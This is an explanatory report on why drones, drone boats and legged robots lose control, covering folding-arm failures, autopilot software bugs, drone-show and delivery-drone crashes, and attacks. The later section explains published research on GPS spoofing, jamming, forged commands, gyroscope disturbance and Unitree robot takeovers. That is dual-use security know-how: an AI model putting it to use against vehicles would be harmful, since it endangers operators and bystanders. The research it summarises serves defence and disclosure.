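After the Poole accident, the police force replaced its Matrice 210s with the newer Matrice 300, which has a safety clip for its batteries and displays the wind speed. But the Matrice 300's motor arms fold for transport, and if an arm folds in flight, its propeller moves out of position.

The AAIB's *DJI Matrice M300* (2022) explains how an arm can fold in flight on a drone that seemed sound on the ground. To lock each arm, the operator extends it, slides a collar over the hinge and twists the collar until it clicks. The parts fit so closely that the collar holds the arm rigid even before the operator twists it, so an unlocked arm can feel locked. Motor vibration then moves the untwisted collar outwards until it frees the hinge, and the forces on the spinning propeller fold the arm.

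On 21 November 2021, at Blacon, near Chester, a drone crew heard a cutting noise just after launch. The drone spiralled upwards and then dropped. One arm had folded far enough for its propeller to hit the propeller in front.

Two accidents earlier that year took longer to develop. On 3 August, a Matrice 300 was searching for a missing person at Old Trafford, Manchester. Nine and a half minutes into the flight, at a height of 63 metres, one of its arms folded back. The Aviation Safety Network's *Accident DJI Matrice 300 RTK unreg., Tuesday 3 August 2021* (2023) reports that the drone began an emergency landing on three rotors but came down in a steep arc and was destroyed. DJI thought it highly likely that somebody had not fully tightened the arm's collar.

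On 17 August, another fell from about 30 metres at Cam, Gloucestershire, after an 18-minute search. Three of its arms had broken away with their collars still in place, while the fourth had apparently broken at the hinge and its collar was loose. The AAIB's *DJI Matrice 300* (2022) treats an unlocked arm as a possible cause but says the evidence is not conclusive. If a collar can take nine minutes or more to work loose, a pilot's normal take-off and control check cannot show that the arms are locked.

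The same thing happened over West Bridgford on 1 June 2026. The police drone had been in the air for just over four minutes when the pilot received an alert on the controller to land and check the arms. According to UKNIP, reporting the AAIB's findings, the drone was then at 380 feet and 355 metres from the pilot, and the propulsion warnings and spin began nine seconds later.

No reaction could have saved the drone in those nine seconds. It would have had to fly at about 140 km/h to get back to the pilot, or descend at 13 m/s to reach the street, much too fast for a safe landing. A parachute might have softened the impact, but only a check before take-off could have prevented the failure.

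Investigators found three collars secure and the rear right one detached from its thread. DJI concluded that the operator had not installed that arm correctly. The pilot had set up the arms at the start of the shift and did not check the locks again before this flight. The force's checklist did not require a recheck, even though the AAIB had described the problem in detail four years earlier. The force now requires a check of every collar before take-off, repeated by a second person if one is available. These checks can catch an unlocked collar, but a collar that held the arm in place only when locked would prevent the mistake.

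### When the autopilot shakes the drone out of control

A drone with four sound rotors can still lose control because of the way its autopilot corrects errors. The motors need a moment to change speed, so during a fast wobble a correction can arrive so late that it pushes the drone in the direction it is already moving. The lag, measured as a fraction of one full swing, is

lag = 360° × frequency × delay

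If the autopilot's corrections arrive 20 milliseconds late, they lag a wobble of 5 swings per second by 36 degrees, which is usually harmless. At 25 swings per second the lag is 180 degrees, and every correction reinforces the wobble. If the autopilot reacts strongly enough at that frequency, each swing is larger than the last. A flexible frame makes this more likely, because it vibrates at its own natural frequency and the gyroscopes register the vibration as rotation of the drone.

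When a drone's propeller speeds swing up and down, it can climb suddenly and uncontrollably. Part of the reason is that thrust rises roughly with the square of a propeller's speed, so speeding up adds more lift than slowing down by the same amount removes. A propeller whose speed swings smoothly by 50% either side of its average produces about 12% more lift than one turning steadily at that average. Powerful drones have the additional problem that their propellers can speed up from a hover much more than they can slow down. A drone that can lift 11 times its weight, for example, hovers at about 30% of its maximum propeller speed.

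van Beers, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors*, tried to detect the growing instability before control is gone. Their idea comes from ecology, where a system close to a tipping point recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances. A simple model shows how to measure this:

next deviation = a × current deviation + random noise

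Here, a is the fraction of a disturbance that remains after each time step. If a is 0.5, the disturbance halves in one step. If a is 0.95, halving takes about 14 steps, and if a is 1, the disturbance never dies away. In this model, a is also the correlation between consecutive measurements, so software can estimate it from the measurements without a model of the drone.

The Delft University of Technology team applied this to differences between the four rotor speeds, sampled 500 times a second. They removed the slow trends and calculated the correlation over a short moving window. Their detector takes the typical recent correlation as a first estimate P of the probability that control is being lost. It then compares recent values with those from normal flight and those expected near loss of control, giving each a similarity score, S_normal and S_loss, that together add up to 1:

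updated probability = P × S_loss / (P × S_loss + (1 − P) × S_normal)

If P is 0.8 and S_loss is 0.7, the result is 0.90, just above the alarm threshold of 0.88 or 0.89, though the real detector averages this calculation over roll, pitch and yaw. To forecast the time remaining, the team ran several detectors with windows of different lengths. The detector with the shortest window normally reacts first, and the gaps between alarms indicate how quickly the trend is developing.

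One method was tested on 91 real losses of control with four small quadcopters. In 83 of these, the drone was made to spin at up to 2,000 degrees per second until it tumbled. The other eight were flyaways, four caused by a vibrating frame and four by sensor noise combined with gusts from a large fan.

| Drone | Mass | Losses of control correctly detected | False alarms in normal flights |
|---|---|---|---|
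| DataCan75 | 56 g | 48 of 49 | 1 of 6 |
| CineGo | 265 g | 34 of 34 | 2 of 11 |
| SuperKnight5 | 480 g | 4 of 4 (flyaways) | 1 of 1 |
| DamselFly | 510 g | 4 of 4 (flyaways) | 1 of 13 |

The one error was an alarm that came before the dangerous spin had begun. On the same 49 flights, the best of four neural networks from earlier work got 43 right and gave six premature alarms. The new method also needs no recordings of crashes. On the CineGo, it detected as many losses when the team assumed that the correlation would lie between 0.9 and 1 near loss of control.

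The flyaways are the harder test because the team reused settings chosen for the CineGo, although they adjusted two of the windows for the DamselFly and gave the detector examples of normal flight from each drone. The detector caught all eight flyaways, which is encouraging, but eight is a small number and the timing was poor. The method gives at most about 0.9 seconds of warning, and its average forecast error was about 0.7 seconds for the DamselFly and 3.1 seconds for the SuperKnight5.

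Five false alarms in 31 normal flights would be too many if each one forced a landing. The rate might be lower in everyday use, because some of these flights included violent manoeuvres. The SuperKnight5's false alarm came during rotor-speed oscillations that van Beers and colleagues consider a real danger sign, so a pilot might have found the warning useful.

The average warning on the DataCan75 was 0.44 seconds. That is too short for a pilot to work out what is wrong, but the drone's control loop runs 4,000 times a second and could act about 1,760 times before the tumble. How it should respond is still an open problem, because the detector does not correct the instability or identify its cause. The detector also needs the instability to build up gradually, so it cannot reliably predict a sudden failure such as an arm folding.

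## What part do software errors and automated decisions play?

A drone with sound motors, a charged battery and a clear radio link can still fall because its own software switches the motors off. Software leads to a loss of control in three main ways:

- The code departs from its specification. A programmer forgets to cap a speed, for example, and the drone flies off faster than anyone intended.
- The code is correct but gets wrong data, such as a heading from a compass that a steel bridge has disturbed.
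- The code and the data are both right, but the designers did not foresee the situation. A route that was clear at dawn may have a crane standing in it by nine.

Correcting the code prevents only failures caused by coding mistakes. Failures caused by wrong data require better sensors or cross-checks, and those caused by unforeseen situations require a different design.

Accidents often combine these causes. On 25 March 2025, a Phoenix Wings Orca, a winged drone, was approaching a landing site beside a hospital in Coventry when its motors stopped at a height of 60 metres. The AAIB (2025) found that the remote pilot and a safety pilot each had a hand controller for the drone, and that the safety pilot's was still in its "disarm" position at takeoff. When the drone came within range of that controller, the mismatch between the two controllers and a software bug cut the power. The shutdown also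 disabled the emergency parachute. One remedy is to fix the bug. Another is to block takeoff when the two controllers' settings don't match, which would also protect the drone from similar undiscovered bugs.

### How many bugs cause crashes?

Belcastro and colleagues blamed software for only 6 of the 100 mishaps they studied, but many of the others remain unexplained. Software faults in PX4 and ArduPilot can be studied in more detail because the developers report and repair them in public.

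*An Exploratory Study of Autopilot Software Bugs in Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) examined 569 reports that developers had labelled as bugs and fixed, out of 8,560 closed reports in the two projects. Two of the researchers sorted them in three rounds over half a year, judged 168 to be specific to drones, and traced these to eight root causes: limits, mathematics, inconsistency between software and hardware, priorities, parameters, hardware support, corrections and initialisation.

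Limits are a good example of how a small omission can matter. PX4 had 1,306 of them, covering quantities such as the steepest permitted descent. In one case the software calculated a target velocity and then failed to check it against the maximum, and the drone flew away. The repair scales the horizontal velocity down whenever it is too high:

new velocity = velocity × (maximum speed / current speed)

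This reduces the speed without changing the direction. In another case, developers had let a throttle value range from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, so the software could command negative thrust, which would crash a fixed-wing drone.

Taylor, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Avis*, reviewed 394 bug reports from 2016 to 2019 and kept 215 after discarding duplicates, false reports, faults in development tools and descriptions too vague to follow. In 68% of these, the drone behaved illogically without any hardware fault, but nine in ten of those bugs had no visible effect on the vehicle. Another 20% were "sensor bugs", in which the software mishandled a sensor failure. Sensor bugs made up 40% of the bugs that caused crashes, twice their share of the total.

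These figures suggest that roughly 17% of the 215 bugs led to a crash. About 34% of the 44 sensor bugs, or 15, had serious results. If those 15 are 40% of all the bugs that led to a crash, there were about 37 such bugs. The estimate is imprecise because "serious" also includes flyaways. It also doesn't measure how often drones crash, since each bug counts once however many aircraft it brought down, and both samples contain only reported faults.

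Taylor and colleagues give an example of a sensor bug that would be hard to notice. If the inertial sensors fail in the last two metres of a landing, the autopilot detects the failure and starts to fly home on satellite positioning. This response is sensible at 50 metres, but satellite height is too imprecise for a climb that begins so close to the ground, and the drone crashes. Finishing the landing would have been safer. The programmers had not checked the failsafe at every stage of a flight.

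### What automated testing has found since

Testing every combination of faults is impossible. A drone with seven sensors has 127 possible combinations of failed sensors, and if the software reads the sensors 1,000 times a second, each second of flight has about 127,000 possible failures to test. Taylor and colleagues narrowed the search by assuming that faults do most harm when a drone changes flight modes. Their program runs the autopilot's code in a simulator and disables sensors around those changes.

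One bug-finding program found ten previously unknown bugs in PX4 and ArduPilot, two of which developers had confirmed by the time of publication. It also caught all five old bugs that researchers had put back into the code, while a rival method based on statistics caught none. But the program covers only sensors that stop working, and many of the flyaways in accident reports began with a sensor that kept sending wrong readings.

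Changes of mode were again the weak point in *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026), which tested a search-and-rescue drone system by fuzzing, meaning that a program feeds the software many unexpected inputs. Fuzzing exposed eight failures. The system's developers had found only one of them in 18 months, a missing command to land, despite automated tests, extensive simulation and frequent field trials. The study reasonably argues that the other seven also matter, because such failures could make a rescue drone fly away or get stuck in the air. They may need an unusual sequence of events, though, since none of them had turned up in 18 months of use.

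*RouthSearch* (2025) reports a bug in ArduPilot's Brake mode, which should stop the drone as quickly as possible. In simulation, the drone instead missed its stopping point and circled endlessly. The same study made PX4 crash in Hold mode by changing three tuning values, which set how strongly the autopilot reacts to the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. The PX4 crash differs from the Brake mode bug because the code worked as configured. An owner who mistypes a tuning value could produce the same result.

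In *Mission (Im)Possible*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) used language models to find 105 previously unknown flaws in the PX4 and ArduPilot autopilots, the largest number found so far. Their system has three software agents. The first reads selected parts of the autopilot's code and proposes a possible flaw, the second writes a test and runs it in a simulator, and the third checks the flight log to see whether the flaw occurred. The researchers then confirmed the flaws by hand.

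One of the PX4 flaws shows why ordinary testing misses such things. A mission can store the height of a waypoint relative to home, so the software adds the two:

target height = waypoint height + home height

Suppose the waypoint is 50 metres above home and home is 100 metres above sea level. The drone climbs to 150 metres. If the operator then corrects the home height to 110 metres, the code that checks for arrival uses a target of 160 metres, but the code that steers still uses 150. The drone never registers its arrival and can circle indefinitely, even though nothing crashes and each part of the program looks correct on its own.

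Another PX4 flaw occasionally prevents the drone from pausing its mission when the operator tells it to, because two modules share a record of the drone's status without coordinating their access to it. The total of 105 suggests that many flaws remained after years of public use, but it does not measure how often any of them affects real flights.

### Drone shows at Durham and Orlando

On 29 March 2025, one of 540 drones in a show at Durham climbed out of formation. The AAIB (2025) reports that vibration, possibly from a worn motor, had corrupted its estimates of position and height. The estimates wrongly showed the drone descending, so the autopilot added thrust, as it should in a real descent. The drone reached 196 metres, left its geofence and automatically cut its motors. It landed in a hedge 50 metres beyond the 60-metre strip the organisers had kept clear. The geofence may have reacted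 late because it relied on the same corrupted estimates.

The show at Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida, on 21 December 2024 used the same model, the Uvify IFO, a quadcopter that weighs just under 1 kg. The wrong data in this case came from the crew's preparations. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes the evening step by step.

The operator, Sky Elements, had laid out 500 drones on a small peninsula. About five did not accept their launch data. The crew worked on the Wi-Fi and had all 500 connected about five minutes before the start. They then rebooted the whole fleet. All but two drones showed green. The crew removed those two, and the countdown began.

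The drones did not rise in even layers as planned. The crew had never sent the launch parameter file, which contained the final flight paths. As the drones lit up and moved towards their first picture, they shifted position and height and collided. Many fell, and one flew quickly towards the audience. About 48 drones were affected, roughly a tenth of those flying, and five of these probably sank in the lake.

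Two further errors reduced the distance to the crowd. The crew had set up the show with a rotation of 7 degrees, which moved the geofence too close to the audience. They had also set the fence to 5 metres instead of the company's usual 1 metre. A 7-degree rotation moves a point 100 metres from the pivot by about 12 metres, so the rotation probably mattered more than the 4 extra metres of fence. The drones collided because of the missing file, and the misplaced fence helps explain how one could reach the spectators.

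That drone hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest. His parents told FOX 35 Orlando that the impact knocked him out and he needed open-heart surgery (*Missing flight path file led to loss of control*). His mother later sued the city and several companies, according to News 6's *City of Orlando, several companies face lawsuit over holiday drone crash* (2025).

After the collisions, the pilot let the show continue. Pausing it would have taken several steps, and the pilot judged that drones returning through the remaining traffic would be more dangerous than continuing. The remaining drones finished the show and landed safely, which supports the decision, but the crew had no quick and safe way to stop a swarm that had partly failed.

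The NTSB calls its findings preliminary and had not published a final report by November 2025. A spokesperson had said the investigation could take up to two years.

Sky Elements called the accident isolated and blamed actions outside its procedures. It now allows more time before a show and requires two licensed pilots to confirm the preparations independently. These measures should help, but they depend on people noticing an omission. The drones showed green without the file they needed, so a stronger safeguard would be to have each drone report which file it holds and to prevent it from starting without the right one.

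### Amazon's MK30: lost control or unseen obstacle?

Amazon's MK30 delivery drone takes off vertically on six propellers, then flies on wings. It weighs just under 80 lb (36 kg) empty, and no pilot steers it. Only some of its crashes began with a loss of control, though they look alike in news videos.

| Date and place | What happened | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024, Pendleton, Oregon | Two drones collided in a test of engine failure | Unclear |
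| 16 December 2024, Pendleton | Two drones cut their motors in the air | Loss of control |
| 21 February 2025, Pendleton | A drone hit a cart, stopped, rose again and crashed | Collision with an obstacle, then loss of control |
| 1 October 2025, Tolleson, Arizona | Two drones hit a crane | Undetected obstacle |
| 18 November 2025, Waco, Texas | A drone clipped a cable and landed itself | Undetected obstacle |
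| February 2026, Richardson, Texas | A drone hit an apartment building | Unclear |
| 20 November 2026, Huntington Woods, Michigan | A drone hit a cable and fell onto a garage | Undetected obstacle, then loss of control |

#### The motors that stopped in the air

The two crashes on 16 December 2024 happened four minutes apart at Amazon's test range. Each drone shut down its propellers while coming in to land, one at 217 feet (66 metres) and the other at 183 feet. A 36 kg drone falling 66 metres releases about 23,000 joules, nearly as much as the Airspeeder's impact at Chichester.

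RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces the NTSB's finding that the probable cause was an improper altitude indication from a recent software update. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that the MK30 measures its height with lidar, a sensor that times reflected laser light. False lidar readings indicated that the drones were on the ground, so the software stopped the propellers, as it should after a real landing.

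The sources agree on the false altitude but disagree about the weather. Bloomberg, citing NTSB documents, reported that the update had made the lidar more prone to errors in rain, and that both drones were flying in light rain. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says there was no rain in the area that day, according to the NTSB's final report. This matters because a fault that needs no rain could appear on many more flights.

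Amazon's previous model, the MK27, also had two metal prongs underneath that pressed in when they touched the ground. One of Bloomberg's anonymous sources said that the software accepted a landing only if two of the three sensors agreed. Under that rule, a false lidar reading in the air would not have been enough on its own. Amazon called it irresponsible to assume that the older system would have prevented the crashes, and said the MK30 was safer overall. If the source described the rule correctly, Amazon's objection is weak for this particular failure, though the rule doesn't show how safe the MK27 was overall. Amazon has since changed the MK30's software to use several sensor inputs, and the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), approved the changes in March 2025.

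#### The cart, the crane and the cables

In February 2025, testers deliberately put a cart in an MK30's delivery area while flying another drone above the MK30. According to the NTSB's *Amazon MK30, N265PA, accident occurred on February 21, 2025* (2025), the MK30 detected the other drone, descended to avoid it and struck the cart. It came to rest on the ground, then made an unplanned climb, began to oscillate and crashed. The investigators found that the collision led to the loss of control.

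The Amazon drone that hit a crane at Tolleson had not malfunctioned. NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025), an independent site's copy of the official record, says Amazon did its morning scan for obstacles at 6.58 am. Workers raised the crane between 7.30 and 8.00, and the next scan was due around midday. At 9.49, in clear daylight and calm air, the drone was flying level at its planned height of about 200 feet when it hit the boom, and nothing on board made it turn away.

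A second drone hit the same crane nine minutes later. It left the delivery centre at 9.56, seven minutes after the first collision, according to the times in NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025). The loss of the first drone evidently did not stop Amazon's system from sending another along the same route. The second drone dropped from 200 to 60 feet in its last four seconds of data. It was flying east and its final recorded position was east of the crane, so it had probably already hit the boom when it fell.

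Amazon told Fox Business that there had been no issue with the drones or their technology, and it added inspections for moving obstructions such as cranes (*Amazon delivery drones crash into crane, prompting NTSB, FAA investigation*). Its statement is defensible if "issue" means a malfunction, but it is too generous to the design, which relied on a scan that could be hours out of date. A pilots' association quoted by FLYING argued that two collisions with the same obstacle pointed to a systemic problem, and the second drone's departure time supports that view.

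Thin cables have caused two similar accidents. At Waco, an MK30 clipped an internet cable as it climbed after delivering to a back garden. It then made what Amazon calls a safe contingent landing, in which the drone looks for a clear spot and lands there. A year later at Huntington Woods, near Detroit, a cable knocked off one of the drone's propellers, according to Mint, an Indian newspaper. The drone wobbled out of control, damaged a neighbour's garage and became entangled in power lines, but nobody was hurt. A drone with six propellers can in principle fly on five, but the cable may also have done other damage.

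Michael Healander, whose company helps coordinate drone traffic, including Amazon's, told Detroit television reporter Javed that some low-altitude locations are not mapped well enough and that the aircraft probably needs better detection. Amazon already knew of the hazard from the Waco collision a year earlier.

The crash in Richardson, near Dallas, is harder to classify. Daleo, in *Amazon Drone Suffers Another Crash in Texas*, reports that the drone hit an apartment building. Either a failure to detect the wall or a loss of steering could have caused the collision.

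Amazon said it had delivered hundreds of thousands of packages by drone in 2026 and had reached nearly 6,000 a day by November. Two known crashes is a low rate for that many flights, but the count may be incomplete. People familiar with the programme told Javed that the Huntington Woods emergency was not the programme's first in Michigan. Amazon has not confirmed this. The FAA requires a report only if someone is seriously hurt or damage to property other than the drone exceeds $500.

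### Navy drone boats in the wrong mode

In June 2025, an accident with a US Navy drone boat, a much larger vehicle than a survey drone, involved a mistake that could happen with any autonomous vehicle. A support boat was towing the drone boat out of Channel Islands Harbor in California when the drone boat's engine started. It surged past and capsized the support boat, throwing the captain into the water. In DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a Navy spokesperson blames an "inadvertent command" but doesn't say whether a person or a machine sent it.

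Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, excerpted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026), gives a fuller explanation. An operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that disabled a safety lock, and the boat switched to autonomous mode, in which it had to stay at least 80 metres from every other object. That rule makes sense on the open sea, but the boat was tied to the vessel it had to avoid. It sped up, slowed down and swerved on its rope. After the support boat capsized, the drone boat turned back towards it, for reasons that remain unclear. Another captain steered between the drone boat and the man in the water, and a third boat picked him up.

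Nobody on the support boat could take over the drone boat's controls. The Navy's programme later added a physical button that blocks accidental commands and a prominent display of the current mode. For the avoidance rule to work in every situation, the designers would still need to tell the software when the boat is under tow.

In a second test off California that July, a drone boat stalled, and another rammed it while officials were still trying to fix the software, Reuters reported in August 2025. *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California* (The Maritime Executive, 2025) describes footage of the moving boat hitting a wave, riding over the other's foredeck and apparently carrying on. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from software failures combined with human error, including poor communication between the boats' onboard systems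 and autonomy software supplied by other companies. Neither account explains why the moving boat did not steer around the stationary one.

### When a learned model chooses the action

None of the investigations described here found a learned controller at fault, so their records can't be used to estimate how often one fails. In a learned controller, a neural network trained on examples or simulated flights turns sensor readings into commands, or a language model picks the next action from a description of the task. *Dependability of UAV-Based Networks and Computing Systems* (2025), a survey, lists incorrect parameters and malfunctioning networks among the faults that could cause such a system to make unsafe navigation decisions.

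Coding mistakes are harder to tell from unforeseen situations when the controller is a trained neural network. When PX4's programmers forgot to cap a velocity, another programmer could find the missing check and add it. A network's behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numbers, and no single one sets a speed limit. If the network flies a drone too fast in an unusual gust, its training probably included too few similar gusts, and the remedy is to retrain and retest it.

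Testing can only establish so much. If a controller fails on a fraction p of flights, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent flights is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a drone fails on a fraction p of its flights, the chance of seeing no failures in n flights falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. A laboratory that completes 100 flights without a crash can therefore rule out only failure rates above about 3%, with 95% confidence. To rule out rates above one in 100,000, it would need about 300,000 flights without a failure, or 50 days of deliveries at Amazon's present rate. The flights would also have to resemble those the drone will make later, and retraining the network restarts the count. The same calculation applies to hand-written code, which can also fail, as Amazon's faulty update shows, but engineers can also inspect its rules one by one.

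Small error rates also accumulate when a language model plans a task step by step. If each step is right 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the task, a 50-step task succeeds only about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). A planner that notices and corrects its mistakes will do better.

A language model's performance can also depend on the information it receives. In a small trial, Liang and colleagues asked four models to find the PX4 home-height flaw. GPT-5.4 found it in all three attempts when given only the relevant code, but none of the models found it when given the complete source files. The models only read code, so the result does not predict how often they would crash a drone. It does suggest testing a model with the same cluttered information it will have in use. Engineers can also add a simple monitor that blocks unsafe commands from the model.

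## Can an attacker cause a loss of control?

An attacker can make a drone or robot lose control. Researchers have pulled drones off course with false satellite signals and have taken over the software of walking robots by radio. Confirmed attacks on civilian drones in everyday use are much harder to find. Investigators did not establish that an attack took place in any of the accidents at Goodwood, Wallsend, Amsterdam or Sydney.

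Most attacks imitate a fault that also happens by accident, such as a lost radio signal or a wrong position reading. The vehicle responds as it would to the accidental fault, but an attacker can choose when the fault occurs and keep adjusting the false input.

| Attack | What the vehicle's software has to work with | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming the command link | No commands | Waits, then returns home or lands |
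| Jamming satellite signals | No satellite position | Holds position by camera, or drifts and may land |
| Imitating satellite signals (spoofing) | A plausible but false position | Flies normally to the wrong place |
| Forging commands | What looks like an order from the operator | Obeys |
| Disturbing a sensor | A false reading, such as a rotation that is not happening | Corrects for it, which creates a real error |
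| Taking over the software or cloud account | Whatever the attacker supplies | Unpredictable, because the attacker may have disabled the failsafes |

### Jamming

Jamming means transmitting a signal strong enough to drown out the one the receiver needs. Satellite signals are especially easy to drown out because they come from about 20,000 km away, according to WTOP News' *Europe faces stray Ukrainian drones as Kyiv targets Russian oil exports* (2026). By the inverse-square rule, the signal from an equally powerful transmitter 1 km away would be 400 million times stronger at the receiver.

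If the attacker jams only the command link, a drone with a return function flies home, which may also take it out of the jammer's range. If the attacker also jams satellite navigation, the drone cannot find its way back.

Security forces also use jamming against hostile drones, with mixed results. Specialists in the focus group held by Grispos and colleagues pointed out that some drones emit no signals for a jammer to disrupt. Jamming can also make a drone stop and hover over the site the guards want to protect.

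### Steering a drone with false satellite signals

When the satellite fix jumps accidentally, the autopilot moves the drone the opposite way, and spoofing exploits the same response. To move a drone 300 metres west, an attacker makes it appear 300 metres too far east.

*Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes an early demonstration at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. On 19 June 2012, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security, the University of Texas team targeted its own Hornet Mini, an unmodified drone weighing about 10 lb (4.5 kg). While the drone hovered at about 60 feet (18 metres), a transmitter about 620 metres away took over its satellite receiver with false signals. These made the drone appear to move, so the autopilot flew it in the opposite direction to compensate.

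The team could also push the drone downwards, even though it took its height from an altimeter and ignored satellite height. Its state estimator still used the vertical speed from the satellite receiver, so a signal that falsely showed the drone climbing made the autopilot descend.

The attacker controlled the drone only briefly, and a safety pilot stood by. Steering it required constantly knowing its true position to within metres. Shepard and colleagues concluded that it was easy to crash a drone this way but hard to steer it precisely. They recommended spoof-resistant navigation for non-recreational drones above 18 lb (8 kg). The drone they had captured was lighter than that and would have been exempt.

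Ten years later, Sathaye, Strohmeier and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs*. They transmitted false GPS signals to commercial DJI and Autel drones in a closed chamber. The drones were still vulnerable, but taking them over completely required carefully adjusting the signals in real time.

### When the failsafe helps the attacker

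In December 2011, Iran captured a CIA surveillance drone. An Iranian engineer claimed that Iran had jammed its command link, which made it head for home on satellite positioning alone. He said Iran then supplied false coordinates so that it landed in Iran. Shepard and colleagues call the claims highly questionable, because the drone should have been using encrypted military signals. But the method is plausible against a civilian drone, whose return function would work as designed and land it in the wrong place.

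An attacker can similarly use a geofence against the drone's owner. *Tractor Beam* (Noh, Kwon and colleagues, 2019) reports that in 2015 two researchers forced a DJI drone to land by making it appear to be inside a no-fly zone.

Noh and colleagues studied what four consumer drones did when their satellite signal failed and then came back. Two DJI Phantoms and a Parrot Bebop 2 hovered without satellite positioning, then resumed using it as soon as a signal returned, even a false one. This makes sense for a drone flying between tall buildings, where reception often drops out, but it also lets an attacker mislead the drone again after an interruption.

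The fourth drone, a 3DR Solo, checked ten times a second whether its speed from satellite signals matched the speed predicted from its inertial sensors. After more than ten errors, it stopped using satellites and did not resume automatically. This blocks further spoofing, but it also leaves the pilot to fly by hand after a signal dropout that no attacker caused. The team got around the check by keeping the false signals consistent enough not to trigger it.

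In field tests and simulations, the researchers moved all four drones in directions the researchers chose. The error in direction was below 3 degrees for the Phantom 4 and below 20 degrees for the Phantom 3. Over 100 metres, errors at those limits would put a drone about 5 and 34 metres to the side, respectively. These are old models, so the figures are weak evidence of how a current drone would respond.

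### False commands and disturbed sensors

PX4 and ArduPilot drones exchange messages with ground stations in MAVLink, a format that is unencrypted by default, according to *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025). The study traces how ArduPilot handles commands that override a mission and describes how false commands could redirect a vehicle without changing its software. The lost-link failsafe would not react, because the vehicle would still be receiving commands.

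An attacker can also disturb a sensor physically, for example with sound or laser light. In *Blind Spot in Sensor Fusion*, Han and Kim show why the gyroscopes are a weak point. To keep a hovering drone from rotating, the autopilot holds the gyroscope reading at zero. If the reading includes a false rotation of 3 degrees per second, the autopilot turns the drone the other way at the same rate. The reading is then zero, but the drone keeps tilting further.

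In 50 simulated flights with a gyroscope disturbance of about this size, the drone was leaning 38 degrees after nine seconds and drifted an average of 405 metres before the estimator began to bring it back. A comparable disturbance to the accelerometers moved it only about 2 metres. The estimator can check acceleration directly against the satellite receiver's speed measurements, but no other sensor measures rotation, so it can only infer a gyroscope error from the drift that follows.

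Han and Kim then trained a program to vary the disturbance and steer the drone into a target area 10 metres in radius. It succeeded in 85% of attempts and evaded a leading detector in 76% of those successes, or about 65% of all attempts. They also redirected a real drone. However, they assumed that the attacker could already control the sensor error precisely and track the drone's motion. They describe the result as an upper bound rather than a complete physical attack.

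Attackers can also exploit a drone's camera. UC Irvine (2026) researchers tricked the camera-based target tracking of a DJI Mini 4 Pro, a DJI Neo and a HoverAir X1, drawing the drones close enough to catch with a net gun or crash. They reported the flaw to both manufacturers. An attacker who can handle the drone before take-off could also tamper with its flight controller's power supply. In laboratory tests, *Glitch in the Sky* (2026) found that this could make the controller skip its failsafes.

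### Taking over a robot's own software

Ground robots can also be hijacked. The best-documented cases involve Unitree, a Chinese company whose legged and humanoid robots are cheap enough for many researchers to buy. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (April 2025) reported a hidden access route in one Unitree robot. Unitree replied that newer models, including the Go2 robot dog and its humanoids, were unaffected.

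Those newer models had a different flaw. Security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found that anyone within Bluetooth range could take complete control of the software on the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids (IEEE Spectrum, *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, 2025). The robots all used the same built-in keys. According to the researchers, an infected robot could search for others nearby and infect them without human help.

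Makris and Finisterre contacted Unitree in May 2025. The company stopped replying in July, and the two researchers published their findings in September. Their public demonstration only restarted the robot. Nine days later, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. Makris was also worried about a Go2 that Nottinghamshire police were testing, and said the force had ignored a warning.

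The two researchers also examined the G1 in detail with Víctor Mayoral-Vilches in *Cybersecurity AI* (2025). They called its security design the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot, but the robot was sending sensor and status data to outside servers every five minutes without notifying its operator.

An attacker may not need to be nearby. In the talk *Skynet Starter Kit*, Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao reported a flaw in Unitree's cloud service that let them take over any G1 connected to the internet.

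Another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, found new flaws in the G1 in 2026. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that he took over the robot wirelessly and showed that the attack could pass to another G1. The test used two robots in one room, so it does not show how far an infection would spread in a warehouse. Laflamme warned that an intruder could switch off collision detection on a machine weighing about 90 lb (41 kg). Unitree fixed the cloud part of the flaw within about two months and paid a $5,000 reward, a much better response than in 2025. But *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot* (SC Media, 2026) reports that when the flaws became public on 27 August, nobody had confirmed a fixed version of the robot's own software.

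These disclosures show that an intruder could have controlled the robots. They do not describe a real intruder who did, or anyone hurt.

Interfering with the radio link is a lesser threat to a walking robot than taking over its software. Sabouri (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, warns that a communication delay of 50 milliseconds can make a four-legged robot miss its footing on stairs, but accepts delays of 50 to 200 milliseconds for ordinary hand-held control. The warning makes most sense for a robot whose leg movements depend on a remote computer. A robot that balances with its own computer should stay upright when the link is slow, though it may still walk into something.

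### Drones that crossed borders in wartime

The largest real-world record of drones straying amid jamming comes from the war in Ukraine. The drones in this record are long-range attack drones, much larger than survey drones, but many depend on the same satellite signals.

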